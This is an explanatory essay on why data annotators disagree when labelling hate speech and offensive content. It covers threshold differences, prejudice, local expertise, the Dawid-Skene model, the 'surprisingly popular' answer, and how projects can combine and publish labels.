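A difference in how often annotators say yes isn't enough to tell why they disagree. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's agreement with them was 0.08 and 0.11 on AC1, another agreement score that corrects for chance. The difference in rates would have kept these scores low even if the newcomer had been careful. If the newcomer had only used a lower threshold, saying yes to every item that the others did and to many more, the scores would have been about 0.27 and 0.17. If the newcomer's answers had been unrelated to theirs, the scores would have been about −0.13 and −0.16. The actual scores are closer to the first pair than to the second, so a lower threshold could account for much of the disagreement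 but not all of it.

### Prejudice

A low threshold raises an annotator's ratings whoever the item is about. If prejudice is at work, the direction should change with the group. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found this pattern in two studies of American crowdworkers. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their attitudes. A scale of racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Its correlations with the ratings were:

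| | Anti-Black posts | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as offensive | −0.51 | not significant |
| Rated as racist | −0.57 | +0.09 |

People who scored higher on racist beliefs saw less racism in posts that attacked Black people and slightly more in harmless posts in a dialect associated with them. The squared correlations show that these scores account for about 33% of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the dialect posts. In the other study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings each. The result for anti-Black posts was the same, but the link between racist beliefs and rating the dialect as offensive narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that prejudice makes annotators overlook racism is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them condemn the dialect.

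Part of the large correlation may come from measuring the same opinion twice. One of the anti-Black posts reads "Where is white history month?", and a person who denies racial inequality on the scale may agree with it. But such agreement is also how prejudice would produce a wrong label in a project meant to detect racism.

These group results can't show that a particular annotator's label came from prejudice. To test for prejudice, a project can prepare pairs of messages that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the author's name, and present the two versions far apart. If an annotator repeatedly rates the version with the foreign name as more offensive, prejudice is the likely cause. The change mustn't alter what the message means. Swapping dialects, for instance, could turn praise into an insult, and a knowledgeable annotator should then rate the two versions differently.

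### Asking annotators for their reasons

An explanation can show which cue an annotator noticed, which a label alone can't. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected 1,933 explanations for *VariErr NLI*. When the annotators later reviewed the explanations, they stood by 88.6% of their own. Removing labels that annotators had given but no longer supported raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, so much of the disagreement remained after people had corrected what they saw as their own mistakes.

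A withdrawn label isn't always a careless error, though. In one item, annotators read that newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each and decided whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the text contradicts this, but rejected that answer after reading colleagues' explanations that the text gives no maximum price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the contradiction label as reasonable. The annotator may have learned something or may just have deferred to colleagues. Asking annotators to review their own explanations before they see anyone else's would help distinguish the two.

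Annotators can also sort their disagreements themselves. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, they marked each disagreement as an error, a subjective difference or only an apparent conflict. Before this review, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside the apparent conflicts, exact agreement was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining cases, they accepted that the other annotator had understood the comment and the instructions.

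An annotator's reasons are most useful when someone can check them. If an annotator says that a phrase is an insult in a certain town, project staff can ask other residents about it without telling them the disputed label. They can also tell new annotators what the phrase means and see whether their labels change, much as in the experiment on dialect and toxicity. Prejudiced people can give respectable reasons too, so a fluent explanation shouldn't count for much until someone has checked it.

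Projects can ask the other annotators whether they understood the item. Davani and colleagues offered the answer "I do not understand this message" to 4,309 people in 21 countries who rated English social media comments. On average, participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it for 6% of items, and those in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China chose it for 2%. It seems unlikely that North Americans understood these comments less well. Some people are probably more willing than others to admit confusion, so a majority that reports none may still have misunderstood the item.

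### Experts and students in Chicago

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared annotators who knew a community with annotators who had studied it. Both groups labelled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from 173 users connected to a young Chicago gang member who died in 2014. The domain experts were two African American Chicagoans, one a community member and the other an outreach worker for a violence prevention organisation. The other annotators were two social work students, one African American and one White.

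| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The researchers combined each pair's labels and found that the pairs conflicted over aggression on 19% of the tweets, or about 350. They then calculated a statistic that they call "annotator bias":

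annotator bias = (tweets only the experts marked − tweets only the students marked) / (all tweets on which the pairs conflicted)

The result was +0.9. The two kinds of conflict add up to 100%, so the experts were the ones who saw aggression in (1 + 0.9) / 2, or 95%, of the conflicts. This number is calculated in the same way as Giorgi and colleagues' intensity score and, like that score, doesn't show which pair was wrong.

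Interviews with the experts suggest that knowledge explains part of the difference. The experts distinguished "throwing up" a gang sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows contempt for that gang. The statistics fit this account. The pairs conflicted over aggression in about 42% of the 572 tweets with hand gestures. These roughly 240 tweets made up around two-thirds of all the conflicts. A gesture didn't make the students significantly more likely to see aggression, so more students with the same training would probably have missed its importance too.

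The experts recognised other things that the students had not. One identified a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home, so she labelled the tweet as loss. Both recognised drawn faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed. These examples are convincing evidence that the experts knew more than the students, but they don't explain the gap in aggression labels.

For substance use, the direction reversed. When a student and an expert disagreed about a tweet that showed a joint, it was the student who labeled it "substance use" about 95% of the time. So the experts didn't just say yes to everything. The students may have taken any visible joint as proof, while the experts considered what the tweet was about.

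The experts could still have had a lower threshold just for aggression. Patton and colleagues suggest that they "may label more content as aggressive as a way to maintain safety", because someone they know could die if they miss a threat. Later accounts sometimes state this as a finding, but the researchers didn't test it. They also suggest that the students may have played down aggression to avoid stereotyping the community. Some of the data fit a difference in threshold. The pairs disagreed unusually often over tweets that showed handguns, which the students could recognise without local knowledge.

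The two pairs also received different training. The students had lessons on the area and its gangs, watched 20 users' accounts for a week and practised on 100 posts with feedback. The researchers taught the experts to use the software but gave them no definition of aggression, because they wanted the experts to supply one. Some of the conflicts may therefore come from different definitions.

One person's habits could have a large effect on a pair's labels. The experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of the tweets, and about two-thirds of those tweets contained hand gestures, the cue they were supposed to understand. The experts acknowledged in the interviews that some wrong codes were slips. The study had no independent reference labels, so nobody can calculate d′ for either pair.

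A follow-up could give everyone the same definition, teach some of the students what the gestures mean, and ask for the probability of a threat instead of a yes or no. If the trained students' answers moved closer to the experts', knowledge would be the better explanation for the disagreement. If everyone gave similar probabilities even though their labels had differed, the better explanation would be that they set different thresholds for calling something a threat.

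### When knowledge takes a label further from the rules

Knowing more doesn't always bring a label closer to the reference value. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States read statements by political parties on four issues. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw the party's name or just "X", and whether the statement was clear or vague. For example, a clear statement was that Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult, and the vague version was that they say many immigrants are crossing the border. Participants answered that the party was in favour, was against or took no stance, or that they didn't know.

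Under the strict scoring rule, "no stance" was the correct answer to every vague statement. An American who knows the Republicans' policies might reasonably answer "against", but would be wrong by that rule. The researchers later added a more lenient rule that accepted an inferred position on most of the vague statements.

People mostly agreed about the clear statements, whatever their politics. Ideological distance from the party had practically no overall effect on accuracy. In the Netherlands, the estimated effect was about 0.2 percentage points for each step on an 11-point left-right scale. For vague statements, distance made a difference of about 10 points in the Netherlands under the strict rule and about 5 points in the opposite direction in the United States under the lenient one. The paper's results section reports the predicted effect in the Netherlands, but its conclusion reports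 it in the United States. People with more political knowledge were more often correct in the Netherlands but less often correct in the United States.

The abstract says that ideology and knowledge "can interfere" with judgements, which is stronger than these results justify. An unplanned analysis did find that hiding the party's name made people about 15 points more accurate on vague statements, probably because they had been using what they knew about the party. A project can avoid calling this bias by telling annotators whether to label what a sentence states or what an informed reader would infer.

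*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that labels for American images and Dutch texts differed significantly by annotators' gender and political identity. These differences could come from annotators' opinions, their thresholds for applying a label, or their knowledge.

### Lived experience as expertise

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from the 1970s and 1980s onwards, holds that people's social position can give them knowledge that others lack. People with little power often have to understand both their own world and that of the people above them, who can get by knowing only their own. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) gave the example of Black domestic workers, who saw White families from inside the home without belonging to them.

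The argument applies to annotation in a limited form. People targeted by coded insults have good reason and many chances to learn them, while outsiders usually have neither. When the correct label depends on recognizing such an insult, members of the targeted group are therefore more likely to be right. They have no such advantage on unrelated tasks such as counting cells, and any one of them can still be wrong. Alison Wylie argues in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) that standpoint theory needn't claim that the oppressed automatically know better or that all members of a group think alike. In many versions of the theory, people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on their experience, so belonging to the group isn't enough.

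Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), says that a hearer commits testimonial injustice by giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. One of her examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. The jury wrongs him as someone who knows something, and it also fails to learn the truth. A reviewer who dismissed an expert's account of gang signs because of where the expert grew up would make the same mistake.

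An automatic filter that removes outlying labels without using information about who the annotators are doesn't fit this definition, because it involves no prejudice about identity. Fricker doesn't count innocent misjudgements of credibility as testimonial injustice. The filter may still discard the same knowledge, and the people who run it may be at fault for not checking. Fricker also discusses cases where prejudice keeps people from being asked at all, which would cover a project whose organisers never considered hiring residents because they assumed residents had nothing to teach.

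Neither argument shows that a project can tell which annotators know more by asking what groups they belong to. Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to find African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in the larger of their two groups of annotators. In Chicago, both experts and one of the students were African American, yet both students saw far less aggression than either expert. The experts shared a familiarity with the neighbourhoods. Davani and colleagues also found that people from the same region of the world held different moral values, which were related to what they found offensive.

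Members of a group also disagree about matters they know well. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), pairs of legal experts marked the passages that supported the outcome in 76 pairings of a human rights case with an alleged violation, and their agreement was low. Such disagreement is a problem for methods that use agreement within a group to recognise knowledge. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate correct label for each group and treats departures from it as noise. In simulations, the model's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one correct label for everyone. But the simulated members of each group all held the same true opinion, which Ivey and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Under that assumption, one of the two Chicago experts would be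 wrong every time they disagreed.

Annotators' knowledge also depends on which members of a group a project recruits. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2020) warns that people who defer to a marginalised group usually defer to the members who are already present, who are often better off than the rest. A university graduate from an ethnic minority may know little about the slang of a poor neighbourhood where many members of that minority live. To find annotators who know it, a project could ask candidates what a dozen local phrases mean and compare their answers with those that several residents gave independently.

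## Choose how to combine the labels and report the disagreement

An annotator who knows the local slang is little use to a project that then outvotes her. Suppose two of ten annotators recognise a coded insult and the other eight read it as small talk. What happens to the two informed labels depends on how the project combines all ten:

| Method | Result for this message | Effect on the two informed labels |
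|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | They vanish. |
| Low threshold, such as two flags out of ten | Hateful | They decide the result, but two careless clicks would too. |
| Vote weighted by estimated reliability | Usually harmless | They lose weight if the estimate comes from agreement, but may gain weight if it comes from verified items. |
| Soft label (the share of annotators who chose each answer) | 20% hateful | They survive, with the same weight as any other two labels. |
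| Separate label for each group of annotators | Depends on the group | They can decide their own group's label. |
| "Surprisingly popular" answer | Hateful, if annotators expected fewer than 20% to say so | They can win. |
| Average of what annotators expect others to say | Probably harmless | They mostly vanish, because even these two may expect to be outvoted. |

Majority voting remains popular, partly because it is simple. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses it to combine the labels of eleven language models, because it needs no training data and because earlier studies found that it beat more complex methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. The protocol treats labels with more votes as more reliable, which is reasonable if the models' errors are mostly independent, but Kohli's nine models carried about as much information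 as two independent ones.

The easiest way to protect an informed minority is to require fewer votes to flag a message. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that individual annotators missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rarer, so a majority rule is likely to do badly on rare coded insults. Suppose each annotator independently flags 20% of coded insults and 5% of harmless messages. A rule that requires six flags out of ten catches fewer than 1% of the insults. A rule that requires two catches 62% of them and wrongly flags 9% of the harmless messages. But if one message in 100 is a coded insult, about 93% of the messages flagged under the second rule are harmless, so that rule is better for selecting messages for human review than for assigning final labels.

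Weighted methods estimate whose labels deserve more trust. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares its own method with majority voting and four weighted methods: WAWA, MACE, GLAD and the Dawid and Skene model. WAWA repeatedly adjusts each annotator's weight by agreement with the current consensus, so an annotator who often disagrees loses influence whether or not she is right. MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise. GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is.

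According to *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019), most such algorithms "implicitly strengthen the majority answers" and so fail when the majority is wrong. The paper proposes picking out a group of likely experts and taking a majority vote among them. In its illustration, though, the non-experts guess at random and rarely agree with one another. Eight people who all misread the same insult would agree perfectly, so the method could select them as the experts.

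### The Dawid and Skene model, step by step

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to hate speech, their method works like this:

1. Assume that each message has one true label, hateful or harmless, which nobody can observe.
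2. Give each annotator an error table, which records how often that person says "hateful" when a message is hateful and how often when it is harmless.
3. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
4. Treat the guesses as correct, and use them to fill in the error tables and the overall share of hateful messages.
5. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each message is hateful.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

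For step 5, calculate a score for each possible true label:

score = share of messages with that true label × the probability, for each annotator, of giving the label they gave if that is the true label

Multiplying the probabilities for all the annotators gives a score for each label. The probability that the message is hateful is the "hateful" score divided by the sum of the two scores.

This has advantages over a single reliability score. Someone who flags every message is equally likely to answer "hateful" whether or not the message is hateful, so that person's labels don't affect the combined result. Someone who misreads the form and swaps the two answers still provides information, because the table records the swap.

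But the multiplication in step 5 assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Beyond Consensus* adds that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguous items.

### How the model can penalise the only correct annotator

Suppose Carla, Dev and Esi label 20 messages, and only Esi knows the local code:

| Messages | Truth | Carla | Dev | Esi |
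|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 open slurs | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| 6 coded insults | Hateful | Harmless | Harmless | Hateful |
| 12 greetings | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

Majority voting labels two messages hateful and 18 harmless. By that standard Carla and Dev have made no errors, while Esi has raised 6 false alarms on 18 harmless messages, a rate of 33%. In step 5, a coded insult could be hateful only if Carla and Dev had both missed it. The chance of that is zero in their tables, so nothing changes and the calculation stops. Esi is rated the least reliable of the three, although she made no mistakes and the other two caught only a quarter of the hateful messages.

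A better starting guess wouldn't solve the problem. The model scores an explanation by how probable it makes the labels, and these labels are about 90 times as probable if Esi raised six false alarms as they are under the true explanation, that Carla and Dev missed the same six messages. Missing the same six would be a big coincidence if their errors were independent, but they missed them for the same reason, which the model can't represent.

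Now suppose a reviewer shows two of the coded insults to people who know the code, without revealing anyone's labels, and they confirm that both are hateful. The project fixes those two labels in every round and runs the calculation again. There are now four known or presumed hateful messages, of which Carla and Dev caught half. Esi caught all four, and her apparent false alarms fall to 4 out of 16, or 25%. For each of the four unverified insults:

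score if hateful = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

score if harmless = 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.20

The probability that the message is hateful is therefore 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. It rises to 34%, 44% and 52% in the next three rounds and continues towards 100%. Verifying two items has corrected the other four labels and all three error tables.

The result depends on how many items are verified and what kind they are. If only one coded insult is verified, the others settle at 20%. If there had been eight open slurs instead of two, verifying two coded insults would have left the other four at about 17%, because Carla and Dev would have had a good record on hateful messages overall. A project should therefore verify items of the kind in dispute, and preferably estimate a separate error table for that kind. It should also choose them at random from the disputed items and record every result, including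 those that support the majority. If it records only the cases in which the dissenter was right, it will overestimate her accuracy.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

When a project can't verify anything, it can ask annotators for more than their own labels. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer, then selected the answer that was more common than predicted.

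Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, though still fewer than "yes".

Suppose 100 annotators see a photograph with a hand sign and answer the question "Is this harmless?" Of these, 65% say yes and 35% say no. The people who said yes predict on average that 22% will say no, and those who said no predict 31%. The average prediction is

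0.65 × 22% + 0.35 × 31% ≈ 25%

"No" is ten points more common than predicted and "yes" is ten points less common, so the method selects "no".

To see why this can work, suppose annotators know roughly how people respond to such photographs. If the sign is harmless, 10% will call it an insult by mistake. If it is an insult, 35% will recognise it. Nobody is certain which case this is, so everyone predicts a figure between 10% and 35%. If the sign is an insult, the actual figure will be 35%, which is higher than the average prediction. The majority says "harmless" in both cases, so counting votes can't distinguish them.

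Asking people how confident they are doesn't reliably help either. On the Philadelphia question, the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but opposite correct answers, which proves that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the correct answer.

The surprisingly popular answer is guaranteed to be correct only under ideal conditions. People must share an accurate idea of how the votes would divide if each possible answer were true, and they must reason correctly from what they know. The group must also be very large. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes, people must also give their real answers rather than strategic ones. An annotator who hides a view to avoid having work rejected breaks that condition.

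For the method to work, the informed minority must both know the answer and realise that others don't. If the 35 people who recognise the hand sign think it is obvious and predict that 60% will say no, the average prediction rises to just over 35%, and "yes" wins. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* reports another weakness, pointed out by the economist Aurelien Baillon. If people have no idea what others think and guess at random, the average prediction is 50%, and the method returns the majority answer.

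The method is also less reliable with few annotators. Suppose the average prediction stays at 25% and each annotator has a 35% chance of recognising the insult. With five annotators, the method selects the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 24% for majority voting. With 25 annotators, the figures are 83% and 6%. The method is therefore of limited use to projects that collect three labels per item.

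### Test results, and questions of value

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge questions, which were answered by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. For 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which left the method few chances to overrule the majority. This is discouraging for annotation projects, since many recruit from the same platform.

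The tests also contained more misleading questions than an ordinary dataset would. Every question about capitals named the state's most populous city, which is easy to mistake for the capital. The researchers chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. A dataset where the majority is usually right has fewer majority errors to correct.

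The result most relevant to annotation may be from a test in which professionals and students guessed the prices of 90 artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive art is rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes required for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. Annotators who know that most messages are harmless could misjudge a coded insult in the same way.

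None of this settles a question of value, because the proof assumes a true answer that people have evidence about. If a platform wants to know how many users find a joke offensive, and 35% do when people had predicted 25%, the answer is 35%. The difference shows that people underestimate how many others are offended, but it doesn't show whether the offence is justified. A prejudice can also be surprisingly popular. If 35% of annotators approve of a slur and the group expected 25%, the method selects approval. Prelec and colleagues suggest using their method for judgements of artistic merit, but their study of art was about market prices, which have a right answer.

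*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) adapts the method to rankings without requiring each person to rank every item. This could help a project that compares chatbot answers, but only if one ranking is correct.

### Using people's expectations to shrink group differences

In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) also asked annotators to predict what others would say, but used the predictions as the labels. In the hand-sign example, that would record 25% for "no" instead of 35%. This lowers the informed minority's share, while the previous method uses the same predictions to recover the minority's answer.

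Researchers recruited 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans and asked them to rate, from 0 to 1, how far they agreed that political statements, such as "more guns mean less crime", were arguments. Participants then gave a range for the average judgement of a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans, or of each party separately, and the researchers used the middle of the range as the label. In the larger experiment, the gap between the two parties' medians fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for arguments on the Democratic side and from 0.14 to 0.01 for those on the Republican side. Bonuses for accurate predictions made no noteworthy difference.

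Jakobsen and colleagues call this a reduction in bias because they define bias as a systematic difference between groups. Predictions that differ less between groups aren't necessarily more accurate. For the Democratic arguments in the larger experiment, the average judgement was about 0.67 and the average prediction about 0.58, partly because people overestimated how strongly Republicans would reject them. The researchers had chosen statements that met the definition of an argument they gave participants. By that definition, the predictions narrowed the gap between the parties but moved both further from the correct answer.

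Predictions are more useful for estimating what a population thinks. Jakobsen and colleagues found that with fewer than 19 annotators, the average of their predictions was closer to the whole sample's average judgement than the average of their own judgements was. When all the annotators came from one party, predictions remained better up to about 40 annotators. A project that can afford five labels per item might reasonably ask for predictions as well. But the analysis used only four statements, all of which had divided the parties in a pilot. The project must also already know which groups differ.

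Shrinking the difference would be a mistake if one group knows more, or if the project wants that group's judgement in particular. The dialect speaker who knows that "You nasty for that solo" is praise would rate it 1, but she might well predict that most people would rate it 4. If the project keeps only her prediction, it discards the judgement of someone who understands the message and records a guess about people who don't. Keeping both answers takes little extra work, and the gap between them shows which messages she expects others to misread.

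### Predicting an affected group's ratings

Few projects can ask members of every affected group about every item. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model to estimate how those members would answer. The study used an existing collection of more than 100,000 online comments, each rated by five American annotators on a scale from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The annotators had also answered questions about their demographics, the kinds of sites they used and their views on toxic content.

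The system has two parts. One reads a description of an annotator together with a comment and predicts that annotator's rating. The other reads the comment and predicts which group it targets. The system then finds annotators who belong to that group and predicts how they would rate the comment. The researchers compared it with a model that sees only the text and learns to predict the average rating. For members of the targeted group, the mean absolute errors were:

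| What the model predicts | Text only | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| A member's individual rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The variance among members | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The error on the group's average fell by 22%, but the prediction is still off by more than half a point on a five-point scale. The system must also identify the right group. In a check on 100 comments, it named exactly the right set of groups for 58% and at least partly the right set for 81%. The table gives errors for members of the group the system picked, so some are errors in predicting ratings by people the comment didn't target.

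The system predicts annotators' opinions, so even an error of zero wouldn't show that those opinions are correct. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein want a targeted group's ratings because of its members' experience and their stake in the outcome, but the accuracy figures neither support nor weaken those reasons.

The system is most useful for deciding whom to ask. If it predicts that the targeted group would give an average rating of 3 and the existing annotators gave 1, the project can send the comment to real members of the group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein recommend this use, but warn that the system can't replace adequate representation in the data.

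### What newer methods keep, and what they still miss

*Beyond Consensus*, a survey published in January 2026, covers more than 120 works and describes a move away from predicting one label per item. Some newer models have a separate output for each annotator. Others represent each annotator as a set of numbers, which makes it practical to model thousands of people who each labelled only a few items. A few predict the whole spread of answers for each item.

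According to the survey, the most successful models allow for differences between annotators but share information across them. Many of these models move the estimate for someone with few labels towards the population average. This usually improves predictions, but it could also hide a rare expert who has labelled only a few items. The survey also finds that most fairness evaluations report differences between groups without defining which differences would be unfair. Choosing whose labels to pool is partly a value judgement, so the project can't decide it on predictive accuracy alone.

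*What Majority Labels Hide*, a November 2026 study of Arabic sexism labels, shows how much disagreement a majority label can conceal. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic and disagreed on 34.1% of them. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because each annotator was at least 95.3% accurate on clear control items. Yet the share of comments that an annotator called sexist ranged from 32.4% to 55.3%. The study suggests that the annotators had different thresholds, although the clear control items couldn't test this.

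The researchers trained two language models on these comments in three ways: with the majority label, with soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator. The choice of method made no clear difference to how well the models predicted the majority label. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. A model that is less certain about everything would show the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that the models had learned where people disagree. None of the models could reliably pick out the disputed comments.

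Models were also marked wrong more often where the annotators had disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the models trained on majority labels had error rates of 30% to 45% on disputed comments and 9% to 23% on unanimous ones. Some of these errors may have been correct answers. The errors that the researchers examined by hand included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist. In 14 of these cases, one of the three annotators had called the comment sexist, and the model was marked wrong for agreeing.

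A soft label preserves such a vote but doesn't show whether it is correct. If one annotator in three correctly recognises a threat, a soft label of 33% is a poor answer to whether the message contains one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a voting problem and calls soft labels particularly natural where the correct label depends on people's own experience. They are less suitable for questions of fact, where readers can easily mistake a share of votes for a probability.

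### Which method to use

The target that the project chose at the start should determine the method:

| Target | How to combine the labels | What to do with a dissenting minority |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | Weight annotators by their accuracy on verified items of the same kind. If nobody can verify the items, consider the surprisingly popular answer from a large group. | Check the minority's evidence. Record "undetermined" if nobody can settle the question. |
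| **Written rule** | Take the majority label of trained annotators, and have a reviewer settle disputes by the text of the rule. | Correct the label if the annotator misapplied the rule. Rewrite the rule and relabel if it was unclear. |
| **Population opinion** | Report the mean and the full spread from a representative sample, and reweight an unrepresentative one. With few annotators, consider asking for predictions too. | Keep every sincere label. Don't remove outliers. |
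| **Affected group's judgement** | Recruit members of the group, and report their mean and spread separately from everyone else's. | Keep disagreement within the group. Don't let outsiders outvote it. |

For facts and rules, a project still needs to review some unanimous items as well.

Combining labels is a separate step from deciding what to do with the result. A platform might estimate that 20% of its users find a message threatening and choose to hide any message above 15%. Another platform with the same estimate might use a cutoff of 50%. If both publish that estimate, readers can disagree with a cutoff without disputing the measurement.

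### What to publish

Fleisig and colleagues, in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, recommend documenting how a project selected and filtered its annotators, how many items each person labelled and why it discarded any data. They also recommend releasing individual labels where possible. A project that follows this advice would publish:

- each annotator's labels, under a code number that stays the same across items;
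- the exact question, the instructions, the stated purpose and any limits on acceptable answers;
- how many people it recruited, where, under what conditions and for what pay;
- the number of items each person labelled;
- every filter, with its threshold and the number of people and labels it removed;
- the discarded labels in a separate file, with the reason for each removal;
- the verified items, who verified them and what those people knew about the existing labels;
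- the rule for combining labels, and how many results would change under another reasonable rule.

*What Majority Labels Hide* comes close to this standard. It reports that annotators had to be nationals of the country whose dialect they labelled, born there and still living there, and that they were paid £15 an hour. It also reports that the study excluded 739 comments because fewer than two annotators confirmed the dialect, and that the final quality checks removed no annotators.

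This openness lets readers find a possible weakness. The researchers added the nationality and birthplace conditions after a pilot in which some participants' labels "diverged markedly" from the others'. Some of those participants came from elsewhere, so the conditions may well have been justified, but they may also have excluded informed residents with different backgrounds. The discarded pilot labels would help readers judge the conditions.

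### What to write instead of "biased annotator"

A project should say what it measured and against what. These invented examples show how:

| What the project knows | Wording to use |
|---|---|
| The annotator's ratings differ from the group's | "Over 240 items, Annotator 17's ratings averaged 0.8 points above the group mean. We have not established which is more accurate." |
| The annotator's labels differ from reference values | "Annotator 17 mislabelled 9 of 40 verified items. Eight of the errors were missed hate speech." |
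| The annotator's answers change | "Annotator 17 gave a different answer on 14 of 40 repeated items." |
| The annotator may have relevant knowledge | "Annotator 17 disagreed with the majority on 31 items and cited a local meaning. Independent residents confirmed it for 26." |
| Irrelevant details about people affect the ratings | "In 30 pairs of otherwise identical messages, Annotator 17 rated the version with a foreign name 0.6 points more offensive on average." |

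Only the last of these is evidence of prejudice, and even there, describing what was found is more useful than calling the labels prejudiced, because a reader can then ask whether 30 pairs are enough or whether the names differed in some other way.

For groups, likewise, "Group A labelled 12% more posts hateful than Group B did" is better than "Group A overestimates hate".

### How keeping disagreement can go wrong

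A project that stops removing dissenters can keep spam by mistaking it for real disagreement. If ten of 100 annotators click "hateful" on everything, a birthday greeting gets a soft label of 10% hateful, the same as a coded insult that ten informed people recognised. The individual labels can help separate the two cases. If the same ten people are in the minority on every kind of item, including greetings, the project should test them with clear control items and repeated questions. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest several rounds of qualification tasks before the main work, which can keep out spam without requiring people to agree.

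Another mistake is to treat a group as if it had one opinion. The three Moroccan annotators in the Arabic study had the same nationality, dialect and country of residence, but they labelled between 33.2% and 55.3% of comments as sexist. A report that gives only "the Moroccan view" would hide this difference. Reports should state how many members of the group gave labels and how much they disagreed, and shouldn't present one person's rating as a community's judgement.

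Keeping minority views can also burden the people who hold them. A hate speech project may ask members of a small group to read far more abuse about themselves than other annotators do. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this can be unfair, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve the group any better. Predicting where its members are likely to disagree could reduce the number of items they have to read. Pay, breaks and the right to skip items should reflect the difficulty of the work.

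Detailed records also create a privacy risk. In the data that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used, fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers were shared by more than one annotator. Removing names would therefore do little to protect someone whose other answers an acquaintance could recognise. In a country that persecutes a group, its members may not be safe identifying themselves to the project at all.

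A project can often manage with less information about its annotators. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein predicted individual ratings about as well from three answers (race, opinion of toxic posts and social media use) as from the full set of demographic questions. Projects can also release individual labels without personal details, give group results only where enough people contributed, and let researchers apply for access to the rest. They should tell annotators what they will publish before the work starts, because someone willing to label a message may not want colleagues to know why she recognised it.
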